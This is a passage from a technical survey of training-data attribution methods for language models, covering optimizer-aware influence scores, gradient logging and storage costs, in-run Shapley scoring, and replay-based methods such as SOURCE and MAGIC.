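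In a network trained on digit images, almost all the error left after correcting for the optimizer came from the straight-line estimate of the parameter change. The optimizer mismatch accounted for a larger share of the total error at low learning rates and near the end of training, when the straight-line error is small. Correcting for AdamW is therefore most worthwhile over short stretches of training.

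The paper derives an error proxy that estimates, without retraining, which examples have the least accurate scores. For parameter $i$, the new error at step $k$ is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_k\left(\frac{\|\delta\theta_k\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{k,i}}}+\frac{[H_k\delta\theta_k]_i^2}{\hat v_{k,i}}\right).$$

The first error term comes from the loss's curvature, and the second from AdamW's scaling. Summing these errors over the remaining steps estimates the distance between the predicted and actual changes in the final parameters. The calculation needs one extra curvature-vector product per step. In four tests on small image networks, with 4,992 training examples each, the estimate's rank correlation with the true distance was 0.83 to 0.89.

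The proxy can flag a doubtful score but can't correct it, because it estimates the size of the error but not its direction. It also measures error in the parameters, some of which may not affect the query. Nobody appears to have tested it on a language model.

### Why a stored sketch cannot be rescaled

A developer cannot apply AdamW's scaling exactly to raw sketches that have already been logged, because the sketches no longer contain enough information. Suppose a sketch stores the sum of two gradient entries. The gradients (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give 2. If AdamW multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 10, the correct sums are 11 and 2, but the stored 2 is the same in both cases, so no calculation can determine which sum is correct. A real sketch contains thousands of random sums, but that is still far fewer numbers than the gradient has, so many different gradients produce the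 same sketch.

For a simple one-step score, the developer can scale the query instead. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of AdamW's scaling factors at that step, then

$$q^\top(Dg)=(Dq)^\top g.$$

As with inverse curvature, the software can apply $D$ to the full query gradient before sketching it, although large factors in $D$ add noise. For each training step, this approach needs the full $\hat v$ from that step and a separate query sketch.

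It does not work for AdamW-influence, because the recursion also needs products such as $g^\top Dg'$ between two training gradients, and the log contains only sketches of both.

### Scaling first, or keeping single entries

One remedy is to scale each gradient during training and then sketch the result. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this to select training data at every step. The method holds $v$ fixed at its value from before the step, so AdamW's update becomes a shared term plus a scaled version of each example's gradient. It drops the shared term, which can't affect the ranking, then projects the scaled gradients and compares them with a sketch of an unscaled target gradient. The paper's main training runs had random projection off by default, so they are weak evidence that the sketches are accurate.

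Scaling gradients before projecting them makes capture require more computation. AdamW has a separate factor for every weight, so a layer's scaled gradient is no longer a sum of one outer product per token, and LoGra can't project the inputs and output gradients separately. The software must process every entry of each example's gradient. Forming a separate gradient for each example could add about a third to a linear layer's arithmetic, compared with 1% for LoGra's projections. Wang and colleagues estimate much less computation for AdamW, but their estimate seems to require factors that split into an input part and an output part, which AdamW's factors generally don't.

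A scaled sketch also commits the developer to one use. Influence functions need the raw gradient, which the log would no longer contain.

The other remedy is a random mask, which keeps the same random subset of gradient entries for every example. Each kept entry belongs to a known parameter, so the software can apply AdamW's formula to it exactly. The software can also calculate these entries from the captured vectors without forming the rest of the gradient. AdamW-influence then treats the kept entries as if they were the whole model. This ignores effects that pass through the other parameters, so Deng and colleagues average the scores from several masks.

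*dattri-LLM* tests this on larger models. The researchers trained each model for 16 steps on 512 short texts, then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen text. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the changes in loss on held-out text. The masked versions average over ten masks.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
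| AdamW-influence, all entries | 0.845 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| EK-FAC, full size | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |

On GPT-2, the full version did about as well as MAGIC's exact derivative, which scored 0.833. For OLMo-3-7B, scoring all 64 queries took 170 seconds with the larger masks and 3,444 seconds with full-size EK-FAC. But the training runs were extremely short and used a low learning rate, so they suit a trajectory method especially well.

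Accurate masks are large. Ten masks of 8,192 entries for each of the 196 linear layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B come to 16 million numbers, or 32 MB per example in half precision. The smaller masks take 2 MB, about as much as a LoGra sketch for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### What to save and how much space it takes

AdamW-influence needs both moments at every step, or a way to regenerate them. It also needs the following records:

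- The learning rate, weight decay, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\epsilon$ and step number. The step number determines the correction marked by hats.
- The examples in each batch and the weight of each one in the loss.
- The clipping factor. Many training runs shrink the batch gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit. If the norm is 4 and the limit is 1, every example in that batch counts for a quarter as much.

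AdamW would make almost the same updates if every gradient in a run were ten times larger, because its scaling cancels a constant factor. Clipping multiplies the gradients by a factor that changes from step to step, which AdamW's scaling does not cancel. Dropping an example can also change the clipping factor for the rest of its batch. The AdamW-influence equations have no term for this, even though the Llama test clipped its gradients.

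The next table gives the estimated size of these records for an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps with 1,000 examples per batch. The estimates are based on four bytes per number and eight per example identifier.

| Record | Each time | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Both moments, every step | 64 GB | 6.4 PB |
| Both moments, at 100 checkpoints | 64 GB | 6.4 TB |
| Both moments for 1 million masked entries, every step | 8 MB | 0.8 TB |
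| Example identifiers and loss weights | 12 KB | 1.2 GB |
| Learning rate, clipping factor and other settings | About 40 bytes | 4 MB |

Saving the full moments at every step is impractical, but saving them only for the masked entries adds little to a gradient log. For a batch of 1,000 examples and one million masked entries, the per-example gradients take 2 GB in half precision. The moments add only 0.4% to this because all the examples in the batch share one set.

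The moments also reveal the batch gradient. *dattri-LLM* records them before and after each update, and rearranging the formula for $m$ gives

$$g_k=\frac{m_k-\beta_1m_{k-1}}{1-\beta_1}.$$

If $\beta_1=0.9$ and $m$ rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the optimizer received a batch gradient of $(0.55 - 0.9 \times 0.50)/0.1 = 1$ for that parameter, after clipping. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies any rounding error in $m$ by ten, so a developer should save $m$ in full precision.

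Saving the moments only at checkpoints may be enough for approximate one-step scores. With $\beta_2=0.999$, half the weight in $v$ comes from more than about 690 steps back, so $v$ usually changes slowly; with $\beta_2=0.95$, the figure is about 14 steps. The first moment changes quickly in either case, and the exact recursion requires both moments. A developer can regenerate them by reloading a checkpoint and training forward, but the checkpoint must include the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. Lee and colleagues used these records to resume a run that had stopped at step 88,788.

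### Muon

Some developers have moved from AdamW to Muon, a newer optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with it. Embeddings, output layers and individual scaling parameters are usually still trained with AdamW, so the log must record which optimizer updated each parameter.

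Muon averages the gradients of a weight matrix over time, then adjusts the result to stretch every direction by about the same amount. For example, an average with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) becomes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If removing an example lowers the 3 to 2.5, the update stays the same. Muon keeps one average per parameter instead of Adam's two, so its state takes half the space. But each entry of the update depends on the whole matrix, so the update can't be reproduced from a random subset of the matrix's entries.

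Wang and colleagues approximate Muon's update for one step by multiplying each gradient matrix on the left by a fixed matrix $S_k$, which they calculate from the optimizer's state. They expect Muon to require more computation than AdamW for their type of sketch. A LoGra sketch might avoid most of the extra computation because $S_k$ acts only on the output gradients, so the software could multiply the output projection $P_o$ by $S_k$ once per step and then project every token as usual. None of these papers tests that idea, and Muon does not yet seem to have a recursion like AdamW-influence.

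Exact differentiation does work with Muon over short windows. Lee and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.84 for one.

The scoring formula that matches the optimizer may not be the best one for choosing training data. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) trained small language models on the higher-scoring half of each candidate batch. AdamW's scaling chose the most useful data both for models trained with AdamW and for models trained with Muon. For the Muon-trained models, even plain gradients did better than Muon's own formula. One possible reason is that Muon ignores some differences between examples, which leaves less to rank them by. But the experiments used an approximation of Muon that takes less compute and does not ignore those differences, and they ran each setting with only one random seed. They measured the final model's performance, not whether the scores predicted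 the effect of removing an example. A developer who wants to explain a particular Muon-trained model still needs to know what Muon did with each gradient.

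## What if the questions are known before training starts?

A developer who chooses the queries before training can save a score for each pair of training example and query instead of saving gradients. The queries might be benchmark questions, or prompts that test whether the model helps with dangerous requests. Scoring during training uses full gradients while the optimizer's moments are still in memory, so it avoids projection noise and the need to rescale a finished sketch.

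### The ghost dot product

Because each token's gradient in a linear layer is an outer product, the software can find the inner product of two gradients without forming either one. If one token has input $a$ and output gradient $g$, and another has $a'$ and $g'$, then

$$\sum_{r,c}(g_ra_c)(g'_ra'_c)=\Big(\sum_r g_rg'_r\Big)\Big(\sum_c a_ca'_c\Big).$$

The left side has one term for each weight, or 16.8 million for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The right side needs only 8,192 multiplications for the two sums and one more to combine them. For longer texts, the software adds up this product over every pair of tokens.

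*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the ghost dot product because neither gradient ever exists in memory. The paper adapts it from ghost clipping, which measures the length of each example's gradient in privacy-preserving training.

In the earlier two-token example, the first token had input $(1,2)$ and output gradient $(3,-1)$, and the second had $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Let the query be a single token with input $(1,1)$ and output gradient $(2,0)$. The first token contributes $3\times6=18$ and the second $1\times2=2$, for a total of 20. The full gradient matrices also give 20, since the example's matrix has rows $(3,7)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the query's has rows $(2,2)$ and $(0,0)$, and their inner product is $6+14$.

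A single backward pass supplies everything the calculation needs:

1. Add the query to the training batch and run the forward pass.
2. Run the backward pass on the sum of all the losses. Each text's output gradients depend only on its own loss, so the query's vectors stay separate from those of the training examples.
3. Calculate the ghost dot products in each layer and add them up over the layers.
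4. Form the weight gradient from the training examples alone, so that the model doesn't train on the query.

### The value of one update

An inner product becomes an estimate of an example's immediate effect once it is multiplied by the example's share of the learning rate. If $f$ is the query's loss, example $z$ lowers it at step $k$ by about

$$v_k(z)=\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\nabla f(\theta_k)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

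The example's total score is the sum of these values over every step that uses it. Positive scores mark helpful examples. The TracIn paper had already proposed this sum as an ideal, but used a few checkpoints instead because the full sum seemed to require too much computation.

Wang and colleagues derive the same formula from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add to the earnings when they join the group, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Earlier versions of Data Shapley retrained the model on many subsets of the data. In-Run Data Shapley applies the rule to a single update, treating the batch as the group and the fall in the query's loss as the earnings, and adds up the results over the run.

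The order matters when examples overlap. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and the query's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$, which starts at 2. The batch holds two identical examples, and each moves the parameter up by 0.5. Whichever is added first lowers the loss by 0.875, and the other lowers it by 0.625, so each has a Shapley value of 0.75. The first-order formula gives each a value of 1, for a total of 2, although the loss falls by only 1.5.

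A second-order formula corrects this by subtracting an interaction term:

$$\frac{\eta_k^2}{2B^2}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)^\top H^f_k\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla L(z_{kj},\theta_k),$$

where $H^f_k$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. In the example, this term is 0.25, which brings each value down to 0.75. The term is large for an example that resembles many others in its batch, so near-duplicates share the credit. The Hessian multiplies the same summed gradient for every example in the batch, so one extra backward pass is enough for all of them.

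The next table shows training speeds for GPT-2 on one A100 GPU, from the 2025 conference version of the paper.

| Training run | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| No scores | 76.2 |
| First-order scores, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order scores, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order scores, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order scores, separate gradients | 1.8 |

First-order scoring slowed training by about 7%. If the test used the paper's usual batch of 16, adding the query as a seventeenth text would account for most of the slowdown. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) objects that ghost scoring still requires a backward pass through every layer for each batch. This matters less during training, because the training examples need that pass anyway.

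### Tests with GPT-2 on the Pile

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on part of the Pile for 20,000 steps and scored about 320,000 text sequences, using the Pile's validation set as the query. About 16% of the sequences had negative second-order scores. They then removed all sequences with negative scores and trained a new model on the rest. Whether they filtered by first-order or second-order scores, the new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps.

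Some of the removed sequences were plainly useless, such as blank space from medical papers and strings of meaningless symbols. Others looked normal, and the researchers suspect they differed from the validation set in subject or style. The retraining shows that the group was worth removing on balance, but it doesn't test the score of any single text.

In another experiment, researchers had GPT-4 rewrite three training texts to varying degrees, then used the rewrites as queries. When the rewrite was a new text on a similar topic, the original ranked about 142nd to 146th out of 320,000 on average, compared with 292nd for an influence function computed on the last linear layers and 20,917th for BM25, a word-matching formula. The researchers argue that copyright holders may deserve payment even when a model's output copies none of their words. But a high rank shows only that a text's gradient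 agreed with the query's more than most did, and the researchers did not remove any of the originals and retrain the model.

For a mathematical query, ordinary web pages had positive value in the first few steps, then their value turned negative and approached zero. Scientific papers had by far the largest share of the value over the first 10,000 steps. The average size of the scores shrank as training went on, partly because the loss falls fastest at the beginning. Scores from the data value embeddings described earlier, which account for the effects of later training, instead rise towards the end of a run.

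The first-order formula predicted the effect of one update to within about 10%, and the second-order formula to within about 4%. These figures are for a plain gradient step, although the researchers trained GPT-2 with AdamW.

### A version for Adam

Ding and colleagues adapt the method to Adam by holding the moments from earlier steps fixed and asking how the current gradient changes the update. They replace Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ with a straight-line approximation and drop the smaller terms. Leaving out the corrections for averages that start at zero, the score is

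$$\eta_k\,\nabla f(\theta_k)^\top\left[\frac{\beta_1m_{k-1}}{\sqrt{v_{k-1}}+\epsilon}+\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)}{\sqrt{v_{k-1}}+\epsilon}\right].$$

The first term depends on momentum from earlier batches and is the same for every example in the current one. It can't change the ranking within a batch, but it can distort a ranking over the whole run, because it adds progress caused by earlier examples to each example's score. A developer who wants to compare texts from different steps should probably save only the second term.

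Adam scales each weight's gradient by a separate factor, so the inner product no longer splits into one part for inputs and one for output gradients. Adam causes the same difficulty for LoGra's projections. For a single query, the software could scale the query's gradient matrix once and multiply each token's two vectors into it, but this would also add about a third to a linear layer's arithmetic. Ding and colleagues say that the standard ghost dot product applies but do not explain how their software handles the separate factors.

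They measured a much smaller overhead. GPT-2 trained at 87.85 examples per second with scoring and 92.41 without, a slowdown of 5%. Memory use barely changed. Computing a separate Adam update for each example cut the speed to 25.58 examples per second and raised memory use from 5.2 GB to 13 GB.

The full Adam formula had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects of single updates. The ghost approximation had a correlation of 0.98 with the full formula, but this fell to 0.75 in the first ten steps, when the updates were largest. The approximation is therefore least accurate at the start of training, when a score recorded at each step would otherwise be most useful.

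Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores were useful in practice. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and removed the lowest-scoring examples from a training set of 5,000. The table shows accuracy after retraining with AdamW.

| Share removed | Lowest scores | Random | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% |
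| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% |

The order is right every time, but the gaps are small. At 20% removal, the advantage over random removal is three of the 872 test sentences.

In a search among about 1,000 texts, the Adam version ranked the source of a lightly edited copy 3rd on average, while the plain version ranked it 166th. The plain version's result is suspiciously poor, since the same formula ranked the source of a partial copy first out of 320,000 in the earlier GPT-2 test. The small model or short training run may have contributed to the poor result, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of correcting for Adam.

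### Credit for progress that would have happened anyway

A sum of immediate effects shows which examples lowered the query's loss, and when, but does not estimate how the finished model would differ had it not been trained on them. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own scores, which omit the effect of later updates because calculating it would take too much computation.

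A step's score can be far larger than the effect of skipping that step. Suppose the query is also 3 in the earlier one-parameter model, which trained from 0 towards an example equal to 3 with a learning rate of 0.1. The first of 51 steps gets a score of 0.9, a fifth of the initial loss of 4.5, but skipping it raises the final loss by only 0.00002.

With Adam, a one-step score also misses any effect that momentum carries into later updates. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) treats the moments as state that retains the effect of a change to one batch and passes it on over the following steps.

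Immediate effects are better suited to choosing what to train on next. In tests on an image classifier and Llama 3.2-1B, Deng and colleagues found that selecting data by its effect over a short horizon often worked at least as well as selecting it by its predicted effect on the final model. The best horizon was longer at lower learning rates, where each step adds less error.

### Questions that arise after training

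Saved scores generally don't determine the scores for a new query. If two examples have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ and the only saved query has gradient $(1,0)$, both examples score 1. A later query with gradient $(0,1)$ should score them 0 and 5, but nothing in the log distinguishes them. The exception is a new query that combines old ones. For example, the first-order score for the average loss on 50 saved queries is the average of their 50 scores.

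The main weakness of fixed queries for safety work is that the behaviour that most needs explaining may be one nobody thought to test. Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the missing scores from saved checkpoints, but warn that the result can depend heavily on which checkpoints the developer uses. Data value embeddings, from largely the same team, avoid the problem because they work with any later query.

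### Storage for 1,000 queries

At two bytes per score, the scores for 1,000 queries take up 2 KB for each training text. The table compares this with several sketches for 15 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. It includes the 65,536-number sketch from *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a paper on tracing behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, and the smaller OLMo store that Li and colleagues built with LoRIF.

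| Record | Size per text | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scores | 2 KB | 7.3 TB |
| LoRIF, factor 128 | 40 KB | 140 TB |
| EOGP, 32-billion-parameter model | 116 KB | 420 TB |
| 65,536 numbers in half precision | 131 KB | 480 TB |
| LoGra, 8-billion-parameter model | 1.8 MB | 6,600 TB |

The scores take up about 1/58 as much space as the EOGP log and would match it at about 58,000 queries. A developer who wants only the 10,000 highest-scoring texts for each query could keep a running list of them in about 100 MB.

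Computation sets a tighter limit than storage. The model changes at every step, so the software has to recompute all 1,000 query gradients each time. This adds little computation if the queries are short. With 100 tokens each, they add about 2% to the computation for a batch of 1,000 sequences.

Comparing every query with every example is harder. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a million ghost dot products between these texts would take about 16 times as much arithmetic as training the layer on the batch. Forming each gradient once and reusing it would reduce this to less than half the training arithmetic, but would need far more memory. Comparing temporary sketches instead would take very little computation, but would bring back the projection noise. The ghost dot product is therefore best for a few queries, or for a validation set that needs only one combined score.

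Fixed scores alone are enough for a developer who wants to filter data or follow progress on known benchmarks. If a model might later show unexpected behaviour, it makes sense to keep sketches as well, such as the query-free log that *Traceprop* records in the same training pass. Adding 1,000 scores per text to a 420 TB log makes it less than 2% larger. Exact scores for even a few queries also let the developer check the sketches, by sketching those query gradients at the same steps and measuring how closely the sketched inner products match the exact scores.

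## What can be rebuilt later from checkpoints and data order?

Developers trained most existing models without logging gradients or scores. They can still recompute much of that information, because a gradient depends only on the parameters, the example, the loss and any random choices made in that step. A developer who has only occasional checkpoints can use the nearest one as a substitute for the parameters at a given step, or rerun training from an earlier one up to that step.

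### TracIn and LESS

TracIn estimates how much an example lowered the query's loss over the course of training. With $C$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_C$, the score is

$$\tau(z)=\sum_{s=1}^{C}\eta_s\,\Delta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_s)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate and $\Delta_s$ is the number of steps that checkpoint $s$ represents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses this version with eight checkpoints, which takes eight gradients for every training example and eight for every query.

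The sum credits an example for every stretch of training, even if the model trained on it only once. If the data order is still available, a developer can instead compute each example's gradient only at the checkpoint nearest to the step that used it, which takes one pass over the data instead of eight.

LESS adapts TracIn to choosing fine-tuning data for models trained with Adam:

1. Fine-tune a small LoRA adapter on a random sample of the data, and save the weights and Adam's moments after each epoch.
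2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate example and use the saved moments to turn it into the update that Adam would make.
3. Project these updates to short sketches, and take their cosine similarity with the gradient of the target task.
4. Multiply each similarity by the learning rate and add up the results over the checkpoints.

Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of a gradient. Plain inner products would favour short texts, which tend to have larger gradients. The checkpoints in LESS come from a brief trial run, so the scores predict which data would be useful and do not reconstruct what happened in a finished model's training.

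Neither method accounts for later training that erases an example's effect.

### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method from Bae and colleagues that divides training into segments, does account for it. Within a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\eta$, the method treats the average gradient and curvature as constant. For a direction with curvature $\sigma$, it then needs two numbers:

$$r(\sigma)=\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},\qquad s(\sigma)=e^{-\eta K\sigma}.$$

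Here $r$ is the weight that a gradient in this segment has by the segment's end, and $s$ is the share of any earlier effect that survives the segment. To score an example, SOURCE multiplies the example's gradient in each segment by $r$, then by $s$ for every later segment. It sums the results over all segments and takes the inner product with the query gradient at the end of training.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a segment of 100 steps, TracIn gives every direction a weight of 10. SOURCE gives a direction with curvature 2 a weight of 0.5, and almost none of the effect in that direction remains after another such segment. It gives a direction with curvature 0.001 a weight of 9.95, and 99% of the effect remains. SOURCE therefore behaves like an influence function in high-curvature directions, where $r$ is close to $1/\sigma$, and like TracIn in low-curvature ones. Within a single segment,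 an influence function with damping of $1/(\eta K)$, which is 0.1 here, gives similar weights.

Bae and colleagues estimate the curvature with EK-FAC at each checkpoint, then average the curvature and gradients within each segment. With $C$ checkpoints, this takes about $C$ times as much compute as an ordinary influence function. SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over all positions in the segment, so it requires a record of which segment used the example but not the exact step.

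The table shows the LDS on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments, and TracIn also used six. The last column averages over ten trained models.

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, parameters averaged in each segment | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
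| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Averaging the parameters first halves the computation, because gradients are computed three times instead of six, but it slightly reduces accuracy. Three segments usually did better than one. Bae and colleagues did not vary the number of checkpoints separately, so the results don't show how many a developer should save.

SOURCE had its clearest advantage when models had trained for only three epochs, or on one data set and then another. In these tests, SOURCE using one model typically beat the other methods using ten. Language-model pretraining also stops before convergence, but the largest model in the paper was GPT-2, which the researchers fine-tuned on a small data set. They warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically during the pretraining of a large model. More segments would help, but would require more passes over the data.

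### Reconstructing Pythia's training path

The August 2026 study by Nishida and colleagues shows how much outsiders can learn from a well-documented run. The researchers analysed 18 Pythia runs, with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each run has 154 public checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The data order is also public, so the researchers could sample texts from the batches that the model saw between two checkpoints.

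Their measure of influence needs no query. If an example's own update at step $k$ is $\Delta_z$ and the whole batch's update is $\Delta_k$, the example's contribution is

$$2\Delta_z^\top(\theta_T-\theta_k)-\Delta_z^\top\Delta_k.$$

The first term is large if the example pushed the parameters towards their final values, and the second corrects for the size of the step. These contributions add up to the reduction in squared distance from the final parameters. The calculation treats training as plain gradient descent and uses the checkpoint at the start of each interval in place of the unsaved $\theta_k$.

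During most of the first 70,000 steps of training the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at most about 1% of examples moved the parameters away from their final values. By the end of training, 8% to 10% did. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology relatively more later. This shift also appeared in most other runs, which had different model sizes, starting weights and data orders.

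However, the shift did not appear consistently when Nishida and colleagues used TracIn-style scores with held-out text from one subject as the query. Measuring progress towards step 140,000 instead of 143,000 barely changed the rankings, but much earlier endpoints changed them a great deal.

As the earlier correlations showed, substituting checkpoints for unsaved parameters is least accurate near the start of training. Nishida and colleagues measured the error by rerunning parts of training and saving the parameters at every step. Any developer with the necessary records can avoid the error by rerunning training in the same way.

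### Exact replay

Replay recovers a gradient from an unsaved step as follows:

1. Load the last full checkpoint before that step, including the optimizer state and the other records needed to resume training.
2. Train on the original batches in the original order.
3. Stop at the chosen step and compute the gradient of each example in the batch.

With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, reaching a random step takes about 500 steps of training on average, or 0.35% of a run as long as Pythia's. The developer can produce a complete training-time log by rerunning all of training with capture hooks on. This takes about as much compute as the original run, but separate groups of machines can replay different intervals at once.

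For a short fine-tuning run, replay may even take less compute than analysis after training. *Traceprop* reports that an after-training pass for the gradients and a second one for K-FAC-style curvature often take more compute than the fine-tuning itself.

Replay is exact only if the arithmetic is reproducible. Computers round after every floating-point operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums among many processors, and the order may change between runs or with a different number of GPUs. Exact replay therefore requires deterministic operations, the same software and usually the same hardware layout. Lee and colleagues achieved bit-identical reruns of all 30,518 steps for their 86-million-parameter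 model. Large runs also include hardware failures, skipped batches and manual changes to the settings, and the training record has to list them.

Rounding and GPU differences caused little error in the tests by Deng and colleagues, but their language-model runs lasted fewer than 100 steps, and small differences can grow over longer runs. Lee and colleagues measured growth of 0.4% to 0.5% per step for their derivative. At that rate, a rounding difference would become about 50 to 150 times larger over 1,000 steps, which may be tolerable, but more than $10^{17}$ times larger over 10,000. Closely spaced checkpoints therefore make replay more reliable as well as faster.

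A replay can be tested by comparing it with the next saved checkpoint. If the parameters and optimizer state match exactly, the steps in between are almost certainly right. If they don't, the distance between the two versions shows how far the replay drifted.

### Metagradients and MAGIC

Replay can also show how each training example affected the finished model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) computes metagradients, which are derivatives of a trained model's output with respect to choices made before training, such as how much weight to give each example.

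The calculation needs the model's full state at every training step, from last to first. Engstrom and colleagues use an algorithm called REPLAY to avoid saving all these states. It divides training into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches a segment of $k$ steps. It differentiates through those steps, deletes their states, and moves to the preceding segment.

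For 100,000 steps and $k=10$, this takes five levels of division. The software holds roughly 50 states at a time and runs about six training runs' worth of forward steps, plus the backward calculation. An 8-billion-parameter model's weights and AdamW moments take up 96 GB at four bytes per number, so 50 states need 4.8 TB. Saving all 100,000 states would need 9.6 PB.

*MAGIC* applies REPLAY to data attribution. To test its predictions, the paper removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with the same starting weights and data order, so random seeds added no noise to the results. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, where TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than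 chance. The predicted losses also had the right magnitude. Predictions were less accurate with 20% of the data removed, because the method extrapolates linearly from the original run.

These results are much better than SOURCE's, but the tests measure different things. Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE against averages over retraining runs with different random seeds, while *MAGIC* predicts how one particular run would have changed.

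Each *MAGIC* query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on an A100, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But the compute they need barely rises with more queries, whereas *MAGIC* has to replay training for each one.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays by combining queries. They tested 500 queries on a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories. A separate replay for each query gave an LDS of 0.995. With 100 replays, their best method's LDS was almost half that, at 0.55, and with 50 it was 0.39. The method also needed an extra forward calculation for each replay.

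### When replay works but the derivative does not

A developer can replay an ordinary run perfectly and still get useless metagradients. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often produces infinite metagradients, because a tiny change in the data weights can alter the outcome erratically. They made training smoother for an image classifier by moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final outputs, which slightly reduced its accuracy. A developer has to make such changes before the original run.

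As a workaround, *MAGIC* suggests training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. Replay then gives no scores for the data in those first steps.

The other option is to use short windows, which worked well for Lee and colleagues at 100 steps. At 400 steps, the LDS fell to −0.08 for the smaller model, although the longer windows also used smaller batches. Each window continued training from a checkpoint on new text, so the results show what would influence the model at that stage, while explaining the original run requires the original batches.

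Metagradients can also help select training data. Engstrom and colleagues compared their method with LESS on a pool of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples for Gemma-2B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 42.5% with metagradients, 41.8% with LESS and 41.2% with all the data. On BBH, a reasoning test, it scored 36.7% with metagradients and 35.2% with either LESS or all the data. The metagradient method revised its selection over many rounds, so the gains may not come from more accurate gradients alone. *GUILD* (2026) uses the same replay technique to measure how individual demonstrations affect a robot's learned behaviour.

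### What each record makes recoverable

Every row of the table except the last holds only if the training data still exists. One pass over the data takes roughly as much computation as training on it once.

| Records | Recoverable | Compute | Still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Gradients and curvature at the end of training | One pass | Earlier gradients, effects of data order |
| Weights at spaced checkpoints | Approximate gradients for nearby steps, TracIn scores | One pass per checkpoint | Exact gradients between checkpoints, Adam's scaling |
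| Checkpoints with optimizer state | Adam-scaled gradients at each checkpoint | One pass per checkpoint | The original path between checkpoints |
| Full checkpoints, data order, random seeds and software versions | Any gradient from any step | Part of an interval for one step, one training run for all of them | Nothing, if the arithmetic is reproducible |
| Sketches, projection seed and final weights | Approximate inner products with any new query | One query gradient and a search | Full gradients, exact Adam scaling |

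Data order and seeds take up little storage, and saving them makes it possible to recompute exact gradients rather than approximate ones. They are of little use without full checkpoints, because replay would have to start from the first step.

Outside researchers rarely have these records. Quirke and colleagues point out that developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights, so others can use SOURCE and MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning runs of those models.

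### Deleted documents

A developer may have to delete documents after training, for example after a copyright claim or a privacy request. Web pages also change, so downloading them again may not give the same text. A hash can confirm that a recovered copy matches the original, but nobody can reconstruct the text from it.

If one document is missing from a batch of 1,000, the replayed update differs slightly from the original, and the difference carries into every later step. The developer can limit the error to one interval by restarting from the next checkpoint. But the missing document's own gradient cannot be recomputed, so it is lost unless a sketch of it survives.

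### Reinforcement-learning samples

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data. It generates answers (called rollouts), a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. GRPO, a common version of this method, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly.

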